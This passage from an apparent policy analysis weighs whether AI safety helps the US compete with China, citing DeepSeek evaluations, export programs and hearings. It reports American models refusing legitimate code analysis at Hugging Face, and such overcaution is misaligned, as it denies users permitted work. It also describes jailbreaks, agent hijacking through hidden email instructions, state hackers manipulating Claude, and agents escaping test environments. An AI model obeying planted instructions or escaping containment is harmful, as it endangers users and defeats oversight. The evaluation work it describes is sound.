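The last step of the chain assumes that a disaster in the United States would leave China largely unaffected, which is doubtful for the accidents that worry people most. If a swarm of agents took over much of the internet, as Amodei fears, it would damage Chinese networks along with American ones, and Beijing might then restrict its own developers. Chinese companies would also have fewer new American models to learn from. If American developers lost six months and Chinese developers lost four, D would be only two months. Rules that delayed American developers by six days a year would then help preserve the American lead only if the yearly risk of a disaster were above 20%.

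China might recover faster, since its government can suppress public criticism and direct companies back to work. In that case D would be larger. There is no good precedent for estimating the difference.

An accident in China could also frighten Americans, and American rules would not prevent it. If half the risk of an American backlash came from accidents abroad, rules that halved the domestic risk would remove only a quarter of the total. The threshold for the less burdensome rules would rise from 7% to 13%. This weakens the claim that safety gives the United States an advantage over China, but strengthens the case for working with China to prevent accidents. Egan and colleagues recommend discussing incident response with adversaries as well as allies.

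### Backlash without a disaster

Americans may turn against AI even if nothing terrible happens. In an opinion piece for The Washington Times, Lilla Nora Kiss, a senior fellow at the National Association of Scholars, attributes public hostility toward AI to fears that it will take people's jobs and that data centers will raise their bills. She notes that students at the University of Arizona jeered Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, when he talked about AI, and that more than 230 groups called for a pause in building data centers.

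Safety tests don't address either fear. A company could prove that its model won't help anyone build a biological weapon and still be denied permission to build a data center. If restrictions on data centers are coming anyway, a disaster would add less to them, so preventing a disaster would protect less of the US lead. But a public that already dislikes AI may demand a shutdown after just one serious accident, which would make preventing that accident more valuable.

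Kiss also thinks that warnings about AI help China. She cites a forum on the "existential threat" from AI that Senator Bernie Sanders held in April, where two experts from Chinese institutions discussed uncontrolled competition. She sees a contradiction in Chinese experts urging caution on Americans while Chinese institutions speed up. But the experts' nationality has no bearing on whether they are right, and she does not measure how much such warnings change public opinion.

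If warnings do feed a backlash, safety advocates should also count the months of lead it loses each year, w. The condition then becomes p × r × D > c + w. With a 10% yearly risk and the same r and D as before, light rules would save 0.3 months of lead a year and use up 0.2. The campaign and the rules together would therefore shorten the lead if w exceeded 0.1 months, or about three days.

The June order suggests that warnings can influence officials as well as the public. Anthropic had argued that Mythos was too powerful to release without safeguards, which may have made the Commerce Department more willing to treat a narrow jailbreak as an emergency. Keeping quiet would be risky too. Scanlon and Egan suspect that companies have not disclosed many of the incidents inside their own systems. If the public learned of them only after a disaster, it would have good reason to distrust the whole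 industry.

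## Trust and safety as selling points for American AI abroad

Foreign governments and companies can turn to Chinese AI developers if they don't trust American ones. Supporters of the competitiveness argument think safety work gives these buyers a reason to choose American products. A bank or ministry that tries out a model on its own work will miss most rare failures. If a model fails badly once in 10,000 requests, a buyer who tries 1,000 will see nothing wrong about 90% of the time. Having the weights doesn't help much, since nobody can reliably tell from them whether a developer has trained in a bias or a hidden weakness.

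A buyer who can't tell careful suppliers from careless ones has no reason to pay more for care, so a careful supplier can't recover what it spent on testing. Independent tests help because a careless supplier's model would probably fail them, and common standards let buyers compare the results. Legal liability helps too, because a supplier that expects its product to fail also expects to pay for the damage. Buyers learn much less from a company's own promise, since a careless company can make the same one.

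Even good evidence of safety will change a purchase only if the buyer has enough to lose. Let e be the extra yearly price of the safer model, a the amount by which it reduces the yearly chance of a serious failure, and H what such a failure would cost the buyer. The safer model is worth buying when

a × H > e

In June, Fable 5 cost $45.60 more per million output tokens than the Chinese GLM-5.2. A buyer who used a billion output tokens a year would pay $45,600 more. If Fable 5 reduced the chance of a serious failure that year by one percentage point, its safety would justify the extra cost only for a buyer who would lose more than $4.56 million from such a failure. A bank that customers could sue might lose that much, but a two-person startup doesn't have that much to lose. The one-point reduction is illustrative, and the example ignores differences in ability, which give buyers another reason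 to pay for the better model.

### The American AI Exports Program

The US government's main effort to sell American AI abroad began with Executive Order 14320, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export program, and Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* reports that the department announced it on October 21, the last day. The program is meant to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

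In April 2026 the department published a call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026). It invited groups of companies to offer "full-stack" packages, which had to include hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. American officials would choose packages to present to foreign buyers as a menu. They could also introduce the companies to foreign governments, give their export licenses priority, and refer them for federal financing. The department did not guarantee any of this help or promise that anyone would buy.

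Safety standards have a small role in the program. Applicants must describe how they will protect privacy and security, and name the American or comparable cybersecurity standards they will meet. The selection criteria don't require anyone to test whether a model resists jailbreaks, could help someone build a weapon, or stays under its operator's control. Officials may consider other national security risks, but the department set no test for them.

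The rules on ownership are much more specific. Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company that holds the rights to the model. An American company may build a package around another country's open-weight model, but not around one from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. The program therefore treats American ownership as the main sign that a product is trustworthy. That may reassure buyers who fear Chinese spying, but they learn little from it about how a model behaves.

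The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported that companies had submitted 78 applications to the export program by July. That was three times what officials had expected, according to the news agency IANS in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that they were short of staff.

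The department named the first 33 groups on November 16, four and a half months after applications closed, although it had planned to decide on each complete proposal within 60 days. By then the government had begun writing "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling the United States "the global leader in trusted SI research, development, and innovation". On November 30 the department was due to open a second phase, in which companies can apply for help with a single deal without offering a full stack.

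Inclusion in the AI Exports Program does not guarantee a sale, and any sale that follows might have happened without it. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration not to use the program to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. CNAS (2025) had similarly advised spending public money only on strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver. It also called for affordable projects suited to each importing country and for effective national security standards.

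The largest recent deal is for hardware. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a November agreement to allow the export of tens of billions of dollars of advanced chips. American makers of advanced chips have few rivals, so Qatar's interest is weak evidence that foreign buyers value the safety of American models.

### Four kinds of trust

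Foreign buyers can want several assurances from a supplier, and a model that provides one may not provide the others.

| Kind of trust | What the buyer wants to know | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to misuse | Can someone trick the model into doing harm? | American models |
| Data security | Who can see what users send to the model? | Whoever lets buyers run it themselves |
| Freedom from political censorship | Does the model distort or avoid topics to suit a government? | American models |
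| Assured access | Could someone switch the model off? | Open-weight models, many of them Chinese |

American models resist misuse better than Chinese ones. Chan told Congress in April that investigations by CAISI and others had found that Chinese models lagged behind American ones in basic safety features such as resistance to jailbreaks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* translates a November 2025 report in which CAICT, a state-linked Chinese research institute, also found that attacks tripled the rate at which one Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content.

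Much of the benefit of resisting misuse goes to people other than the buyer. If a stranger jailbreaks a model to plan a cyberattack, the harm falls on the victims, and the developer's other customers may never notice. Buyers do care about some misuse, such as someone tricking their customer service agent into revealing private records. But strict safeguards can obstruct legitimate work, as Hugging Face found in July when American models refused to analyze code used in an attack on the company.

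A buyer who uses an AI developer's servers has to trust both the company and the government that can compel it to hand over data. Many foreign buyers would rather take that risk with an American company than a Chinese one. However, anyone who downloads a Chinese open-weight model can run it on their own computers and send no data to either country. A ministry that cares most about secrecy might therefore prefer a Chinese model on its own servers to an American one in a company's cloud, though a model run locally could still write insecure code.

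Chinese developers have to satisfy their government's controls on speech. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, warns that Chinese models could export those controls and spread propaganda. This risk gives American suppliers a clear advantage with schools, news organizations and public agencies in democracies. The risk matters much less to a factory that uses a model to schedule repairs, and it may not matter at all to a government that censors its own citizens.

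American suppliers are weakest on assured access. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, called the June order against Anthropic's models unprecedented and warned that it had created uncertainty for the AI industry. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that European Union policymakers responded swiftly to the order.

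The risk of losing access works like an addition to the price. Let k be the yearly chance of a cutoff and K what it would cost the buyer. The condition becomes

a × H > e + k × K

If the buyer in the earlier example faced a 2% yearly chance of a cutoff that would cost $1 million, the expected loss would be $20,000 a year. The safer model would then be worth buying only if a serious failure would cost more than $6.56 million, up from $4.56 million. A government that runs essential services on the model might put K far higher.

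Washington has also made access to chips less certain for some countries. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It considers chip diversion unusually likely in these countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting rules, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can get chips more easily than a Malaysian one. The agency also threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

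The new rule may protect the American lead in compute, but it gives the countries affected a reason to look for other suppliers. India is already hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because US export policy has become unpredictable, according to an article in Just Security. Washington considerably relaxed its AI export controls on the United Arab Emirates, according to another article there. That benefits buyers in the Emirates, but buyers elsewhere may conclude that access depends on relations with the current administration.

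Chinese suppliers can't guarantee access to future models either. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, notes that the Chinese government may not keep supporting open-weight development. If it stopped, foreign users would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would gradually fall behind.

### What buyers have chosen

Individual developers have moved toward Chinese open-weight models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face and American developers for 15.8%, according to Stanford figures reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The lead was larger in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on the site were based on Chinese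 models.

The change has been even greater on OpenRouter, a service for switching between AI models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and accounted for about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

Price and openness seem to explain most of this. Chan says developers around the world choose Chinese models because the models perform well at little or no cost, and because developers can adapt them and run them on their own computers. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company uses Alibaba's Qwen because it is fast, capable and inexpensive. Neither explanation includes safety, even though Airbnb presumably wants its customer service agent to behave well.

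OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the world market. Its users are developers who want to compare models and switch easily, while large companies often buy directly from an AI developer or through a cloud provider. Counting tokens also gives cheap models as much weight as expensive ones. If American models handled the other 39% of usage, and American and Chinese developers charged the June prices of Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 respectively, American developers would collect about 88% of the revenue. Many American models cost less than Fable 5, so the true figure would be lower, but Chan also reports that American companies earn far more from their models than Chinese companies do.

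Developers who bring in little revenue can still matter to the competition with China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models make it cheap to use AI in factories, logistics networks and robots, which reinforces China's industrial dominance. Someone who defines winning as having the most widely used technology may give more weight to the worrying download figures than to the reassuring revenue figures.

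Regulated firms and governments have more reason to pay for safety. A hospital may have to explain its choice of model to a regulator, so it benefits from independent test results and a supplier it can sue. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 export groups, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Established American suppliers have an advantage with such customers. But many of those governments may have chosen Salesforce for its ordinary business software, long before they thought about AI safety.

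Some governments care more about having a domestic supplier. In exceptional cases, the export program lets a foreign company provide the main hardware or the AI model in a package for its own country, if American officials decide this serves US interests. Chan reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their cloud services in emerging markets, so buyers there can also get Chinese models without running their own computers.

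These purchases can't show how much safety matters by itself, because American and Chinese products also differ in price, quality and politics. Better evidence would come from banks or ministries that were free to buy from either country and saw safety test results before they chose. Researchers could also ask such buyers to rank safety against price, although people may exaggerate their concern for safety when they aren't spending money.

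### How Chinese developers are responding

If safety does win customers, Chinese developers can make their models safer too. Until recently, most published little about safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 Chinese model releases from 2021 to September 15, 2026, which found that developers published a safety report for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. A count that large probably includes many small models that few developers would think worth a report. There is also no matching figure for American companies, so the percentage doesn't show how large the gap between the two countries was.

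AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul AI summit had fulfilled them. Compliance in other countries was patchy. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab had done more, publishing a plan for reducing severe risks along with the results of its own tests.

Several leading Chinese companies changed their safety practices in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published a system card, an 81-page document describing the abilities and risks of its Hy4 model. The card included independent evaluations of severe risks, which no major Chinese AI company had published before. DeepSeek commissioned an outside organization to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. Such evidence could persuade a cautious buyer, provided the testers were free to report bad results.

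Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October that this cut its score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model. The change shows that Moonshot was willing to give up some ability for safety, but anyone can still download a model that Britain's AI Security Institute found to be about as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

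Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, checked the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages. A gradual release gives a developer time to notice problems. Alibaba added new safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed.

Keeping a model's weights private, as Alibaba decided to do, protects its safeguards but gives up much of what attracts foreign developers to Chinese models. Customers of a closed Alibaba model would depend on a Chinese company's servers and face the same risk of losing access that worries customers of American models. If Chinese companies keep closing their best models for safety reasons, American companies may find it easier to compete on trust.

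The American advantage in testing will probably not last long. If tests before release are as cheap as the Center for AI Policy estimated, Chinese developers can afford them too. Freedom from censorship will probably remain an American advantage for longer, because a Chinese company can't offer it without its government's permission.

Chinese companies also face pressure at home to make AI safer. Thorbecke reports that officials plan legislation covering AI's whole life cycle, and that a government safety framework released in September added the risk of losing control of AI. She thinks the Communist Party has its own reason to prevent AI from acting independently, because such AI could threaten the party's grip on power. Chinese developers may therefore keep improving their safety practices even if foreign buyers don't reward them for it.

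American companies can also lose trust through their own failures. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research.

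The inquiries could help American suppliers if the Commission finds their safeguards adequate. Until then, European buyers have a public reason to hesitate to buy from the two companies. Much of that reason comes from the companies' own disclosures, while a developer that said nothing about a similar accident might avoid an inquiry. Buyers and regulators could therefore discourage companies from admitting to accidents unless they treat companies that hide them at least as harshly.

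## What DeepSeek's 2025 releases showed

Foreign demand for Chinese AI grew quickly after January 2025, when DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its R1 model. Anyone could download R1 for free, and it came close to the best American models in math and coding, but its safeguards were weak. The growth in demand suggests that safety was not what buyers cared about most.

### What DeepSeek released

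DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general-purpose model from December 2024. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rates V3 as comparable to leading closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes the research and experiments before the final training run.

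To make R1, DeepSeek added a stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this method alone, without human examples of reasoning, raised an early version's score on a hard high school math contest from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 added only $294,000 to the cost of V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1, a stronger general-purpose model, in August.

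DeepSeek's app went to the top of Apple's App Store in late January, NBC DFW reported. On January 27 the Nasdaq fell more than 3% and Nvidia's shares lost about 17% as investors reacted to R1. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Washington had particular reason to worry, because American policy assumed that advanced AI required enormous amounts of compute, and export controls were supposed to keep China short of it. A Chinese company now seemed to have nearly caught up for about $6 million.

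### Rival lessons

One response was to remove obstacles and move faster. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI because engineers who were short of chips had to learn to use them efficiently. It recommended that the United States outpace China through domestic investment and an "innovation-friendly AI regulatory climate".

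Dario Amodei drew the opposite lesson about chips that same week, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that V3's low cost was roughly what the industry's normal progress predicted. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell by about three quarters each year. V3 was also somewhat worse than the American models of a year earlier, which he thought should halve the expected cost again. A model on trend would therefore cost about an eighth as much as those models. Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $45 million, an eighth would be $5.6 million, almost exactly what DeepSeek reported.

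Amodei also cited an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion. Nvidia had probably shipped some of them before Washington banned their sale, and could still legally sell others. Smugglers had probably supplied the rest. Amodei thought no export control could have kept a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, but he expected the most powerful AI to need millions, which would be far harder to hide. He wanted Washington to close the remaining loopholes, starting with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia was still allowed to sell to China.

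Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Brookings receives donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, so neither was entirely disinterested. Brookings had a point about scarcity, because Nvidia had slowed the connections between H800 chips to comply with the 2022 American rules, and DeepSeek's engineers put much of their effort into working around the slower connections. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them on far more chips.

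Events since then have not settled the argument. Amodei estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek was matching American models seven to ten months older. In April 2026, CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months. The methods differed, but the estimates suggest that Chinese efficiency didn't erase the American lead and that chip controls didn't widen it.

DeepSeek's success also gave little reason to think safety rules were holding America back, since American developers faced hardly any binding ones in January 2025. Neglecting safety didn't save DeepSeek much money either. It did some safety training on R1, using 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe. If further safety work had doubled the $294,000 cost of training R1, the combined cost of training V3 and R1 would have risen by only 5%. Staff and data would have cost extra, but the total would still have been far below what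 American companies were spending.

Amodei nevertheless agreed with part of the case against safety rules. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. He hoped chip controls could widen America's lead to about two years, and said the country might spend six months of that time making its models safe.

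A small lead can also be a reason to cooperate, because a country that can't get far ahead has less to lose by agreeing to limits. Amodei thought cooperation was worth trying but doubted it would achieve much, guessing that treaties might make things 10% safer. He expected both countries to race unless someone found compelling evidence that AI endangered everyone. He said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

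The remaining lesson was that American companies should sell their models as the safer choice. Early tests gave them evidence for that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, and it blocked none of them. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a DeepSeek model was worse at withholding information about biological weapons than basically any other model Anthropic had tested, though he didn't think it was dangerous yet. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

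### The September 2025 evaluation

CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its results on September 30. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared R1, its May update (R1-0528) and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public tests and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

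The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every capability test, by the widest margins in programming and hacking. The scores CAISI published in December were more mixed. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on four of the tests.

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (Cybench) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| Programming (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
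| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| Competition math (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the group, on every test CAISI listed except the two for hacking. Developers who wanted to download a model and run it privately therefore had a good reason to choose DeepSeek's.

CAISI also disputed DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. It compared the cost of completing a task, so a model with a low price per token could still be expensive if it used more tokens. Across 13 benchmarks, one American model performed similarly to V3.1 and cost 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini.

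DeepSeek's models were much easier to jailbreak than the American models. CAISI gave the models overtly malicious requests, using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. NIST describes earlier CAISI hijacking experiments that used AgentDojo, a testing system from ETH Zurich that gives agents tools in four simulated settings, including an office workspace and a bank. In the September evaluation, also run in simulation, agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents based on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing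 emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

A ratio of 12 could mean failure rates of 12% and 1%, or of 60% and 5%, and the difference would matter a great deal to a buyer. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives absolute rates for one set of tests, in which V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model produced none.

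To test for censorship, CAISI asked DeepSeek and American models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. In a later test with more questions, R1-0528's answers to questions in Chinese agreed with roughly a quarter of the party's talking points, the highest rate of any Chinese model CAISI had tested.

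### Criticisms of the evaluation

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more cautious. It called the results preliminary, acknowledged limitations in its measurement methods, and said it was not endorsing any model, according to MeriTalk.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford called CAISI's report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes "uncensored" models, so he has little sympathy for this kind of testing, but some of his objections are good. CAISI didn't test other open-weight models such as Llama and Mistral, so it couldn't show how much of the safety gap came from DeepSeek being Chinese and how much from its models being open. It also didn't test older American models. If those had done just as badly, DeepSeek might simply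 have been a year or two behind on safety.

CAISI also chose a narrow set of American models, all four of them from OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk pointed out that CAISI had left out Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that has produced misinformation and hateful language. The results are therefore better evidence about two American developers than about American AI in general.

Hartford also complained that nobody outside CAISI could check its private benchmarks. That is a drawback, but public tests have a worse one, because their questions can end up in a model's training data. A private test therefore gives a better idea of how the model will handle unfamiliar work.

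His main complaint was that CAISI had blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and its downloadable weights, which don't. He is right that the difference matters for privacy, and CAISI didn't report finding spyware in the weights. But running the model locally doesn't protect against hijacking. A DeepSeek agent with access to email could obey a stranger's message asking for passwords even if it ran on a company's own computers. Users who download the model also get its political bias, which is in the weights.

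### Later evaluations

CAISI published its next evaluation of a DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in May 2026. V4 Pro matched American models about two months old in DeepSeek's own tests, but CAISI found that it lagged by eight months. On a private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. This gap supports CAISI's use of private benchmarks.

American companies could no longer count on the cost advantage found in 2025, when a comparable American model was cheaper to use than DeepSeek's. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

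CAISI's report on V4 Pro gave no results for jailbreaks, hijacking or censorship, but its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 8, 2026) included V4 for comparison. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. CAISI judged that the model was probably harder to hijack than the other open-weight models it tested, including DeepSeek's, though easier than closed American ones. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American models.

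CAISI changed its methods between 2025 and 2026, so the results don't show exactly how much Chinese models improved. In the newer tests, it used the most effective known attack for each model. It also tested the American models with their developers' extra filters on, while the open-weight models had none. The tests therefore fairly compare what customers would get, but not the models by themselves.

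Buyers can reward safety only if someone publishes results like these. In June 2026, Republican Senator Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Budd, 2026). He credited CAISI's work on DeepSeek with helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". CAISI released its GLM-5.2 assessment after his letter, so it had not stopped entirely. In early December, NIST's list of publications included one on GLM-5.3, released in August, but none on a DeepSeek model newer than V4 Pro.

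### Downloads and bans

CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Cisco's jailbreak results had been public since the end of that month, so developers who cared about safeguards could have known that R1's were poor. The growth in downloads despite those results counts against any simple claim that the safer product wins.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of what buyers want, though, because someone who downloads a model out of curiosity counts as much as a company that builds a product on it. A careful company can also add its own filters, as Hartford recommends, which makes the model's built-in safeguards matter less.

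Some governments and companies restricted the use of DeepSeek. Italy's data protection authority moved to block the app in January 2025, and Texas and Australia soon banned it from government devices. In May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the company didn't let its employees use the app. Representative Darin LaHood later cited CAISI's report in support of the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, according to Axios.

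These early restrictions came months before CAISI's evaluation, and most were about data going to China. Microsoft let customers use R1 on its own cloud service while keeping its employees off DeepSeek's app, so it did not object to the model itself. The bans are good evidence that a supplier can lose customers through distrust, but much weaker evidence that making a model resistant to jailbreaks wins customers.

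R1 also differed from its American rivals in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of safety. It was free, open, Chinese, poorly safeguarded and suddenly famous. Amodei thought part of its appeal was that users could see its reasoning, which OpenAI hid in its competing model.

Comparing R1 with other open-weight models removes some of these differences. CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, had 10% as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as R1 had in its own, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. By these figures, gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads as R1.

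| Model | Developer's country | First-month downloads (R1 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 100 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 10 |
| gpt-oss | United States | More than 200 |

R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking were both Chinese and free to download. Kimi scored higher on all eight capability tests that CAISI listed but had only a tenth as many downloads. If publicity, timing or ease of use can make a tenfold difference between two such similar models, they could easily hide a moderate preference for safety.

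The success of gpt-oss is more encouraging for American companies, because it suggests that they can compete with Chinese ones when they also give their models away. Some of its users may have wanted a safer model or an American one. But OpenAI was already famous, and gpt-oss was small enough to run on much cheaper hardware than the full R1.

A cleaner experiment would offer developers two versions of the same model at the same price, one with stronger safeguards. Some would choose the weaker version, since Hartford makes uncensored models for people who want them.

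## How Congress has received the argument

Members of both parties often say that America must beat China in AI, so it is easy to overestimate how many of them the competitiveness argument has persuaded. Four things a legislator might do would count as evidence, from the weakest to the strongest:

- Repeating the argument. This costs nothing and commits the legislator to nothing.
- Sponsoring a bill. A sponsor puts staff time and reputation behind a policy, but most bills never reach a vote.
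- Voting for it. A vote goes on the record, though a vote for a large package reveals little about any one part of it.
- Changing a prior position. Someone who always wanted safety rules may bring up China only to win over colleagues. If an opponent of the rules comes to support them, something has changed that person's mind, though it may not have been this argument.

Support for rules that bind American developers, such as mandatory testing, is better evidence that a legislator accepts the argument than a vote to keep advanced chips out of China, which may reflect only distrust of China. Rules on American developers are the ones that critics expect to make America lose its lead.

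### From the "dominance" bill to the June 2026 hearing

In December 2024 five senators introduced a safety bill called the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to guard against the use of frontier models to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or to launch cyberattacks. The bill died without a vote two weeks later, when that Congress ended and Mitt Romney, the Republican who led the effort, retired.

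Four of the five sponsors had already proposed federal oversight of the same dangers that April, in a framework whose title referred to "extreme AI risks". They began to talk about dominance after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The bill shows that senators who already wanted safety rules thought the competitiveness argument would help win support for those rules, but it doesn't show that the argument persuaded anyone.

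The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard a version of the argument in June 2025, at a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked for tighter chip controls and more government testing of AI models. The same day, the committee's leaders from both parties helped introduce the No Adversarial AI Act, to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies. That December, Congress used the annual defense act to order the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems, but it did not impose a testing requirement on American developers.

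Congress has not always been swayed by warnings about China, however. In mid-2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and other Republicans tried to block states from regulating AI for ten years, arguing in part that a patchwork of state laws would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from a budget bill. Many senators objected because they wanted to protect children or states' rights, so the vote was not an endorsement of AI safety, but it showed that an appeal to the race with China could fail when it conflicted with senators' other priorities.

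Anthropic returned to Congress in December 2025, when its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Three of his four recommendations would restrict China's access to chips, to chipmaking equipment, and to computing and models that Chinese companies use remotely. The fourth, the only one about safety, was that the United States and its allies promote voluntary standards for "trusted AI", which might begin with a call for developers to test models before deployment and publish the results. He predicted that allied countries would then prefer American models, because the leading Chinese developers did not routinely publish such evaluations.

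Anthropic, though known for its warnings about AI, asked that subcommittee for no binding rules on American developers. It has called for such rules elsewhere, and the hearing's focus on China partly explains the omission. Chhabra also described how hackers working for the Chinese state had manipulated Claude into attacking about 30 organizations, with the AI carrying out 80–90% of the tactical work. Chhabra's proposed response was better AI for defense, though a senator might have concluded that developers should have to prove their safeguards work.

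The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on the subject on June 11, 2026. IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) reported that lawmakers from both parties warned that America could lose its technological edge unless it strengthened "safeguards" around AI. These safeguards were mainly export controls, so the warning only resembles the competitiveness argument. When Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked how worried policymakers should be about advanced chips reaching China, the former National Security Council official David Feith replied, "I think, very worried."

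Republicans on the committee said little that would support rules for American companies. Jim Banks of Indiana argued that no contest matters more for America's future than beating China in AI (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Several other Republicans said that restricting American companies too aggressively could help their Chinese competitors. The two parties agreed on protecting America's lead and keeping chips from China, but this did not change the dispute over safety rules.

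### Chip controls in the defense bill

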